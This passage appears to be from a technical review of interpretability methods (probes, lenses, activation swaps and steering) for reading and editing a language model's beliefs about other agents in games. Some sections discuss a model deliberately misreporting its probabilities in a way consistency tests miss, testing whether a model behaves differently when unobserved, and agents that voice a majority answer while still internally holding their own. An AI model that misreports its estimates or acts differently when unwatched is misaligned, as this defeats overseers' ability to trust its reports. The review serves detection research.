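Probes trained on many of the heads predicted the facts accurately. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The model has about a thousand heads, so the best scores are probably partly due to luck.

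Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by shifting the outputs of the best heads along them while the model answered two-option questions about characters' beliefs.

| Push applied to Mistral-7B | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
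| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The third row illustrates the risk with probes. The probes could read the character's belief, but pushing along the direction taken from them affected the answers no more than a random push did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts may have drowned out its effect.

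Pushing along the direction in the last row doubled accuracy on false beliefs, which is much better evidence that the model uses something related to what the probe reads. However, "believed but false" describes the right answer in every story where the character misses the change, so a push that way could raise accuracy without improving the model's reasoning about the character. This seems to explain most of the gain in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs but fell from 73% to 63% on true beliefs, and the share of stories with both versions correct only rose from 37% to 38%. In Mistral that share nearly doubled, so the push did more than replace errors on false beliefs with errors on true ones.

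### Do the probes survive controls?

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) used the same stories in a larger study, which trained probes on the residual streams of 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Even in a model with 70 million parameters, a probe could read the facts with 95% accuracy. The character's belief was harder to read, with accuracy of about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning the smaller models to follow instructions raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

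In one of two controls, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these probes scored at chance. They take this as evidence that the real probes do not rely on spurious correlations, at least in Llama-2, since Pythia's accuracy was too low for the comparison to be informative. But the control is weak evidence, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, including any misleading cue. A probe that relied entirely on such a cue would also drop to chance if trained on shuffled labels.

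The second control reduced each hidden state to its main directions of variation before training the probe. With far fewer parameters, the probe recovered most of the accuracy, which makes overfitting a less likely explanation. The accuracy could still come from a cue that is itself one of the main directions.

Changing the prompts reduced accuracy more. Probes for the character's belief generally became less accurate when the researchers inserted ten random tokens, added a statement from another story, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. They had expected the last change to help. Telling the model what the character believed at the start raised accuracy. Probes for the facts stayed around 95% or higher throughout. This is a reason to test any probe used on Ana with several log formats, especially if the probe is meant to read what she believes about Ben.

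They also steered the models with a vector, the average difference between hidden states for desired and undesired answers. In Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised the share of stories with both versions answered correctly from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% for the earlier method of steering individual attention heads. Because the vector did not come from the probes, its success does not show that the model uses the information the probes detect. Steering also improved answers in control stories where the event changed nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes a latte. The researchers interpret this as evidence that steering did no harm elsewhere, but it could equally mean that part of the vector pushes the model towards correct answers in general.

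Both studies concern beliefs that the model attributes to a character. Reading the model's own estimate of how often Ana will cooperate is a different task, closer to the one in which trained regressions recovered exact posteriors from letter sequences.

### An observer's answer holds less than its hidden states

In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested hidden states on a task closer to Ana's case, predicting whether an unfamiliar AI agent would accept an offer. The offers came from bargaining games, where two agents divided a sum of money, and negotiation games, where a buyer and a seller haggled over a price.

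A small language model, called the observer, read the public state of the game and the dialogue. Its prompt stopped where the agent's decision would begin. The researchers recorded the observer's final-layer probability of accepting, using only the answer tokens for accepting and rejecting. They also recorded its hidden state, averaged over layers from 60% to 90% of the model's depth.

They gave these measurements to a separate statistical predictor trained on up to 3,000 decisions by agents built on 13 language models, plus 16 games played by the agent it had to predict. The test agents came from a student competition and differed mainly in their prompts and control code. The table gives AUCs with Gemma-2-2B as the observer.

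| Information given to the predictor | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability alone | 0.585 | 0.464 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.701 | 0.536 |
| Game features alone | 0.756 | 0.827 |
| Game features and answer probability | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Game features and hidden states | 0.793 | 0.838 |
| All three | 0.791 | 0.835 |

In bargaining, adding the hidden states to the game features raised the predictor's AUC by 0.037, while adding the answer probability instead raised it by 0.011. Once the predictor had the hidden states, adding the answer probability gave no further gain. The hidden states also helped more in negotiation, but the gains were only 0.011 and 0.004. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, so the negotiation results are weak evidence.

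This matters for projections because the answer probability is a softmax over two options, like the belief score for Ana. A researcher who looked only at those answer tokens would conclude that the observer had little information about the coming decision. Its hidden states contained a good deal more, but most of that information did not appear in the difference between the two answers.

The comparison favoured the trained predictor, which could use thousands of numbers from the hidden state and learn from labelled decisions which ones mattered, while the answer probability is a single number. The prompt also put the observer in the agent's place, so its answer may have reflected what it would do itself. In negotiation, Gemma's untrained answer probability had an AUC of 0.403, which means that it tended to be higher for offers that agents turned down. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.446 and Qwen3-1.7B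 scored 0.717 on the same task. Predictors trained on game features and hidden states scored between 0.837 and 0.863 for all three observers. The meaning of an answer token can thus vary between models, and training with labels corrects for this.

Shapira and colleagues read the answer only at the final layer. An intermediate lens with a longer list of words might recover more, but we can't tell how much from their results. The observer was also never given the agent's earlier games, so its hidden states represented the situation and the dialogue, and any adjustment to the individual agent happened in the predictor. With Ana, the log is in the prompt, so the model has to make that adjustment itself.

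Asking a model directly did worse than the full system in this study. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model than the observers, read the same 16 games and predicted the decision directly. The best version of the full system, which also used features of the dialogue, had an AUC 6.1 percentage points higher than Gemini's in bargaining and 6.7 points higher in negotiation. But the system learned from thousands of decisions by other agents, which Gemini did not see. Gemini also had to answer without reasoning first. In a small pilot with five agents per type of game, reasoning raised its AUC from 0.733 to 0.806 in bargaining but lowered it from 0.720 to 0.642 in negotiation.

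### Checking an answer against a choice

Yamin and colleagues compared a model's stated probabilities with its decisions, without using its hidden states. They asked for each in a separate context so that stating a probability could not influence the decision.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 players a 60% chance of repaying a loan, and in fresh prompts it chooses to lend to 50 of them. If the 60% reflects all the information the model has about each player, the 50 it lends to should repay no more often than the other 50. If 38 of the chosen players repay and only 22 of the others do, the model's choices used information that was missing from its stated probabilities.

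The study applied this test to four models on four medical diagnosis tasks, and all 16 combinations failed. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the problem.

A second test checked whether choices shifted steadily as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, while the other six were consistent with a flat or rising pattern. Llama's answers changed much more when the prompt mentioned a scoring rule than when the researchers repeated the original question.

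Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting. For example, a model that expects Ana to cooperate 80% of the time and Cleo 20%, but always halves its estimates before stating them, would report 40% and 10%. It would pass both tests because its answers still contain all the information in its estimates and still rise with them. The tests can detect answers that lose information or fail to rise with the estimates, but researchers need known frequencies to detect a consistent distortion.

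### Asking about opponents whose beliefs are known

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play hide-and-seek against computer programs. In each round, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins if the actions match, and the hider wins if they differ. Some of the programs store an explicit belief about what the model will do next and update it after every round. The simulator therefore provides exact values for comparison on two targets, the opponent's belief about the model and the probability that the opponent will take each action. The first is an attributed belief, and the second is an expectation of the kind we want for Ana.

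The researchers gave GPT-5.4 histories from 24 recorded matches without identifying the opponent or its rules. Its reports of the opponent's belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for answering 50% every time. These correspond to typical errors of about 16 and 11 percentage points.

The constant guess of 50% is hard to beat because, judging by its error, the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 11 points away from 50%. Still, a separate predictor trained on the same kind of task did better from the same observations, so the histories contained useful information that GPT-5.4 did not report. Asking GPT-5.4 for the opponent's belief as well as the opponent's next move did not reliably improve its move forecasts either.

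In a smaller test, Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's own estimates of the opponent's beliefs with the true ones. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best available action in 52 of 54 decisions instead of 36. True beliefs also led to better choices than shuffled ones, so the improvement depended on the content of the beliefs. The researchers note that a simple rule could turn a supplied belief into a good move.

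GPT-5.4 could therefore use a correct belief much better than it could work one out. This complicates the usual case for reading hidden states, because a model that answers poorly may be concealing a better estimate or failing to express it, but it may also not have one. If it doesn't, even a perfect probe or lens would give a poor number. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether GPT-5.4 had a better estimate, because the company does not release the model's hidden states.

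The benchmark also suggests roughly how much a question can change the behaviour it is meant to explain. In some matches, the model had to name the opponent's strategy and predict its next action before choosing its own. Match scores range from −50 to 50. Against an opponent that learns how the model learns, this format raised GPT-5.4's average by 9.0 points as hider, with no clear effect as seeker. Against an opponent that repeats a winning action and changes after a loss, it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's average by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. The Qwen comparison used older runs whose prompts also differed in other ways, including an ambiguous instruction for hiders, so the questions may not account for the whole drop. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a question added to Ana's game leaves the later moves unaffected.

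After training on good moves, Qwen2.5-7B scored more points in both roles against the opponent that learns how the model learns. The researchers then read the model's probability for the opponent's next action from the logits of the digits 0 and 1. The squared error was 0.131, better than the 0.168 before training but much worse than the 0.052 from always predicting 50%. The test used only six histories and a different prompt from live play, but it compared a two-token readout directly with a known probability. The readout was far too extreme or favored the wrong action too often.

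### Which method suits Ana, Ben and Cleo?

For the current game log, asking the model directly is the best first step. The researcher can copy the conversation after the last round and, in the copy, ask the model for each player's cooperation rate as a percentage, which leaves the original game unchanged. This works with closed models and needs no labels. It suits a capable model with no reason to flatter or mislead the players. Rewording the question shows how stable the answers are, and comparing the answers with the model's decisions about each player shows whether they leave something out.

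A probe is better when the researcher has access to hidden states and can generate hundreds of players in the same format as the log. Training it on the players' true rates shows whether those rates can be recovered from the hidden state. To study what the model expects, it is better to train the probe on the model's own predictions of each next move. If that probe works on new players at "The next player is Ana", the expectation is probably available before the model has to predict a move. With either kind of training, the test should include players whose logs are worded differently.

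Projection is most useful when the researcher has neither labels nor a definite question. A probe for cooperation can only return a cooperation score, and a question about cooperation tends to get an answer about cooperation. The top tokens at Cleo's name might include "revenge" or "bluff", even if nobody had thought to ask about either. Projection also suits studies where any question could signal that someone is checking, such as a study of whether the model treats a player differently when it seems unobserved. On present evidence, though, an untrained projection is the weakest of the three methods for telling 80% from 60%. It also did worse than asking the model directly in Sobotka and colleagues' secret-word game.

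A researcher can also use the methods in sequence. If "revenge" keeps appearing in the projections at Cleo's name, the researcher can write new logs in which some players retaliate and others don't, train a probe to tell them apart, and ask a copy of the model which players hold grudges. If the probe separates the players but the answers don't, the model has information about them that the question did not elicit. If neither separates them, the word probably came from somewhere other than Cleo's record.

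## Does the model act on the belief that is read out?

A lens, a probe and a direct question could all put Ana's cooperation rate at 80% while the model chooses its moves by repeating whatever it did last round. The model might even cooperate more with players who have higher readout scores without using those scores, because the log affects both the readout and the move. In Das and Dube's games, the model's view of its opponent tended to shift before its move did, but this order doesn't prove that the view caused the move. To meet the use criterion, researchers have to change the hidden state, leave the log alone, and check whether the model behaves as if the log had been different.

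### Exchanging two words inside a hidden state

The main intervention that Gurnee and colleagues use is the coordinate swap. In the J-lens, every word has its own direction in the hidden state, and the swap exchanges the amounts of two such directions. To replace "spider" with "ant", it works like this:

1. Take the directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the two words at one layer, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$.
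2. Compute $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. This gives the two amounts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that together come closest to reproducing $h$. If the directions overlap, the shared part is not counted twice.
3. Exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of $h$ as it was.
4. Repeat this at every token position across a range of layers, and let the model continue to its answer.

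The edited state is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c) = h - (c_1 - c_2)(v_1 - v_2)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. For example, let the direction for "cooperate" be $(2, 1, 0)$ and the one for "defect" be $(2, -1, 0)$. The first number, which they share, might stand for the general subject of cooperation games. A hidden state of $(4, 1, 5)$ contains 1.5 of "cooperate" and 0.5 of "defect". After the swap it is $(4, -1, 5)$. The subject of the text and the unrelated third number are unchanged, and only the balance between the two words has reversed.

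Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 similar questions, each time swapping in a random concept from the same category. The answer matching the new concept ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

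The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of the answer, as with "France" and "Paris". But when Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves, the swaps worked in later layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to have used the animal before it had the number.

One swap can also change the answers to several questions. When "France" was swapped for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question, however, only 76 of 192 swaps made the correct new answer the model's top answer, or 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. The failures were mostly cases where the original word was weak in the hidden state. The formula suggests why, since the swap moves $h$ only as far as $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ. Swaps worked worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or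 it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find. Either would be a problem for editing "80%" into "20%".

### What the test would look like for Ana

No published study appears to have run the coordinate swap on a model's belief about another agent. The closest case in Gurnee and colleagues' work concerns the model's own plan. They told a model that its last choice between A and B had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-lens, and swapping their coordinates reversed the choice in both directions.

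For Ana, the two words would be "cooperate" and "defect". If their directions are the same length, the swap reverses the sign of the logit difference between them, so a score of 0.80 becomes roughly 0.20, which is Cleo's rate. Ben's score of 0.50 should hardly change.

Choosing what to measure after the swap is harder. In the spider test, the answer is a number, so the swap can't simply be pushing the model to say one of the swapped words. But if the researcher asks the model for its next move against Ana, the possible answers are "cooperate" and "defect", and the swap might just push the model to say "defect". A better question is how many points the model will most likely score, given the payoffs in Das and Dube's version of the game.

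| Question about the next round | If the model expects Ana to cooperate | If the model expects her to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Points for cooperating with Ana | 3 | 0 |
| Points for defecting against Ana | 5 | 1 |

If the swap changed the model's expectation, the answer would change from 3 to 0 on one question and from 5 to 1 on the other. A swap that merely favoured one number couldn't produce both changes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) relies on the same idea. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to write down the running state of a system with known rules, then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The models applied the next operation to the edited state, and when the researchers changed the operation, the result changed accordingly. The researchers warn that other edits can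 alter behaviour merely by making a particular output more likely.

Gurnee and colleagues swapped at every token position, which here would also turn Cleo into a cooperator, so the edit should cover only Ana's name after the log. The expected points against Ben and Cleo should then stay the same. If the model stores Ana's record at the words for her moves, as the work on lookbacks suggests it might, this edit may have no effect. Editing the move words instead would be close to rewriting the log, and would mostly show that the model's answers depend on the log.

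A fair control swaps random pairs of words, such as "recipe" and "bicycle", and moves the hidden state as far as the real swap does. Neither word is likely to be present at Ana's name, so $c_1 - c_2$ would be close to zero and simply swapping them would barely change the hidden state. If random swaps as large as the real one change the expected points about as often, the original result is not evidence that the model acts on its belief about Ana.

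The researcher should also read what the model writes after the edit. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos pushed hidden states along their cooperation direction at varying strengths. At the strongest push away from cooperation, the model wrote a string of non-English characters, even though the probability of "Cooperate" was a sensible-looking 0.042.

A change in the model's moves wouldn't be enough to show that it acts on the belief, because researchers can also change its moves by changing its disposition. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a model along a direction for altruism, and it gave more to the other player in games where it could share out up to $100. One of these was the Dictator game, in which the recipient has no say, so the model's expectations about the recipient's behaviour shouldn't matter. If an edit at Ana's name makes the model less generous to everyone but doesn't change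 its forecast of her next move, the edit has probably changed the model's disposition.

### When a readable word does nothing

Gurnee and colleagues showed a model short passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states over the question that went with each passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. They found the same pattern in eight passages. The name of the language was about equally visible in the J-lens for all four tasks, but only the answers about the language and the author depended on it.

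When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Replacing the representations of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

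So if a researcher swaps "cooperate" and "defect" and the model's answers about Ana change, its moves may still not depend on those words. The moves might also follow her record closely without either word appearing in the lens. Researchers therefore need to test the moves directly to find out what they depend on.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that intervening on J-lens directions is unusually effective. They estimated directions for unstated concepts from average hidden states, without using the lens, and split each direction into a part that could be built from the J-lens directions of a few words and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the model's answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder, even though the first part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance.

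These results come from Anthropic's models. Davide and Collova (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found the J-lens less useful for editing a smaller model, Minerva-7B. The J-lens revealed somewhat more suppressed words than the logit lens at every depth, for example 25 compared with 21 between 61% and 94% of the way through the model. But erasing a direction for a false answer lowered the quality of the response in 3 of 25 cases. They concluded that the lens is mainly useful for reading.

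### Good information about an opponent, poor moves against it

Sobotka and colleagues come closest to testing whether models act on what they expect of an opponent, though they used trained probes instead of a lens. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent that chose A with a fixed probability the models didn't know. The prompt contained the payoffs and the full history. The researchers applied the probes to the hidden state at the last token before the model's move, and also asked the models for the same information in words.

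They describe two gaps. One is between what the models had observed and what they believed. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own answers, but both became less accurate when the task required more steps. Accuracy was above 75% when the larger models had to match an opponent's record to one of two given strategies, but below 65% when each strategy also depended on whether the round was "blue" or "red". The probed estimates also responded less and less to new evidence. Llama's moved about as much as Bayes' rule requires early in a game, but too little later. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to decode than those in the middle. If Ana's few defections all fell in the middle of a long log, a model like this might overestimate how reliable she is.

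The other gap is between what the model believes and what it does. In 1,000 games with random payoffs, Sobotka and colleagues calculated how much each model would have earned by choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate of its opponent. This beat the model's own play in about 95% of games. The size of the loss is a better measure, because the 95% includes games in which the model lost only a little. Llama's play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have covered 96.2% of the rest.

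The models clearly had useful information about their opponents in an accessible form, but it is less clear whether they had formed an expectation and then ignored it. For the opponent's action probabilities, a simple predictor trained on the raw history did nearly as well as the probe, so the probe may have recovered little more than a tally of past moves. Sobotka and colleagues would still count such a tally as a belief, because they define a belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover.

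They also pushed the hidden states directly towards a different strategy for the opponent. In around 70% of 300 trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance, the model's play moved closer to how it played against an opponent who really used that strategy. So the information has some effect on the models' moves, but not a reliable one.

Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply to the probed estimate, but when B was the best reply, its probability was much lower and varied widely. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' moves considerably. But it didn't consistently earn them more points, so a model can play badly even when its prompt contains an accurate estimate.

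A model can also play well without a readable belief. In the hardest version of the matching task, the probes were least accurate, yet the larger models chose the best reply more often than in the easier versions. The researchers suggest that the models may have chosen moves directly from the history and payoffs, without first working out the opponent's type.

### The same gap in a maze

The gap between belief and action also appears outside games with opponents. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The study covers 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

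The researchers used probes to estimate $q$, the probability the model gave to each possible state of the maze. They inferred $g$, the value it placed on each next state, from its own choices. The belief-action gap is the value the model gave up by not choosing the best action according to those two estimates:

$$R = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s, a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s, a_{\text{chosen}})\right]$$

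Here $g(s, a)$ is the value of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. A more accurate representation of the maze doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap, because the probes identified the model's exact location on new states 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards.

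The size of the improvement is uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's choices poorly. They predicted the chosen direction 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so the two gaps aren't on quite the same scale. Three cases where the model walked into a wall provide simpler evidence. The model chose the blocked direction even though it correctly said, when asked, that the way was blocked.

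The study then compared edits to the written reasoning with edits to hidden states. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was the correct action. The model switched to that action every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

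| Edit to the hidden states over the last 12 or fewer reasoning tokens | Action changed to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Push along a direction associated with an action | 3.6% |
| Push of the same size in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the state with that of another decision | 0% |
| Replace the whole state with that of another decision | 20.8% |

Okcu and colleagues note that these failures don't show that the model ignores the information. They chose this part of the reasoning because a probe could read there how decided the model was, which is different from which way it would go or where it thought the walls were. The model might also hold the information in several places, so editing one would have little effect. The table still gives anyone planning to edit Ana's score reason for caution, because a push along one direction did no better than a random push in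 a place where replacing the whole state changed one decision in five.

### Agents that give in to their peers

*Silent Dissent* examines cases where several models work together and one changes its correct answer to match a wrong answer its peers agree on. The model may have been persuaded, or it may have changed its answer without changing its belief.

The study used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" The agent first answered alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, for example Rome, and the agent answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain, the unstated step. The researchers applied the J-lens and the logit lens where the agent's second answer began, and checked whether "Spain" was among the top 100 tokens.

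Each score in the table is the rate at which the original premise reached the top 100, minus the rate for an unrelated country, city or university. The scores cover only the agents that gave in, and are averaged over layers the researchers fixed in advance. For the last column, the researchers hid the agent's first answer from it.

| Model | Agents that gave in | J-lens | Logit lens | J-lens, first answer hidden |
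|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents often still represented their original premise while stating the majority's answer. They weren't merely copying the premise from their earlier answer, since the last column rules this out by hiding that answer. Hiding it also raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%.

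The J-lens's lead over the logit lens is less certain than it appears in the table. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers had picked layers where the J-lens did better on a separate set of questions. The lead also depends on the cutoff of 100 tokens. When they compared ranks without a cutoff, the J-lens still did better for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, but there was no difference for Qwen3.6-27B, and the logit lens did slightly better for Gemma.

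To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, the researchers added its J-lens direction to the hidden states of agents that had given in. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. In Gemma, where the premise was about as readable as in the larger Qwen, adding its direction had no more effect than adding the unrelated one. Adding it had no effect in Llama. These tests were exploratory, and the researchers chose the best strength for the added direction after seeing the results.

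All these scores measure the agent's own premise about the world, so they aren't evidence of what it thought of its peers, such as whether they were reliable or would object. The agents that gave in also represented a premise that would fit the peers' answer, such as Italy for Rome, more often than agents that had only heard the answer mentioned. But in most categories the peers' answer fitted many possible premises, so this may only reflect an association with the answer. The study doesn't claim that the agents worked out what their peers were thinking.

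### Three ways to explain a mismatch

Suppose Ana's score is 0.80 and the model defects against her. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is consistent with the score, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever Ana does. To test whether the model acts on the belief, the researcher needs a game in which the best move depends on what she does.

A researcher can let the model choose between cooperating with a partner, which earns 3 points if the partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, and a safe option that always earns $s$ points. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $3p$ points on average, which is 2.4 with Ana and 0.6 with Cleo. The researcher raises $s$ from 0 to 3 and records where the model switches to the safe option. A model that maximizes its average score and acts on accurate beliefs will switch at 2.4 for Ana and 0.6 for Cleo.

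If the model doesn't do this, its belief about Ana may play no part in its moves, just as the word "Spanish" played no part when the model continued the passage. Or the belief may play a part but be outweighed by something else, such as caution or the preference for the letter A. A cautious model might switch at 1.8 for Ana and 0.4 for Cleo. If the researcher tested only $s = 2$, the model would choose the safe option against both players, and its beliefs about them would seem to have no effect.

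Finally, the readout may be wrong. *Silent Dissent* describes an earlier attempt to read an agent's preferred answer to a multiple-choice question at the point where the agent stated an answer. As a check, a coordinator told the agent which letter to report, whatever it thought. The agent's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases, even though it was known to differ from the reported one. Taken at face value, that readout would have implied that every agent had sincerely changed its mind.

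Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" at Ana's name helps to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Switching points before the swap | Ana's switching point after the swap | The model's forecast of Ana's next move after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief is unused | the same for Ana and Cleo | stays the same | changes |
| Something outweighs the belief | different, but not 2.4 and 0.6 | moves towards Cleo's | changes |
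| The readout is faulty | may differ | stays the same | stays the same |

Real cases may be mixed. For example, a model could use one representation of Ana to answer questions and another to choose its moves. The switching points would then differ before the swap, but the swap would change only the forecast.

The last row is also the hardest to interpret, because a swap can fail even when the readout is right. Swaps failed on 30% to 46% of Gurnee and colleagues' 50 questions, where the concept was known and the model was using it. The researcher should first confirm that swaps work in the same model on simple cases such as the spider.

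If they do, the next step is to replace the entire hidden state at Ana's name with the one from a log in which she mostly defects. If this lowers her switching point and the swap doesn't, the model uses information about Ana that is stored at her name, but not in the directions for "cooperate" and "defect". If replacing the whole state has no effect either, the model probably gets its information about Ana from elsewhere in the text, such as the words for her moves.
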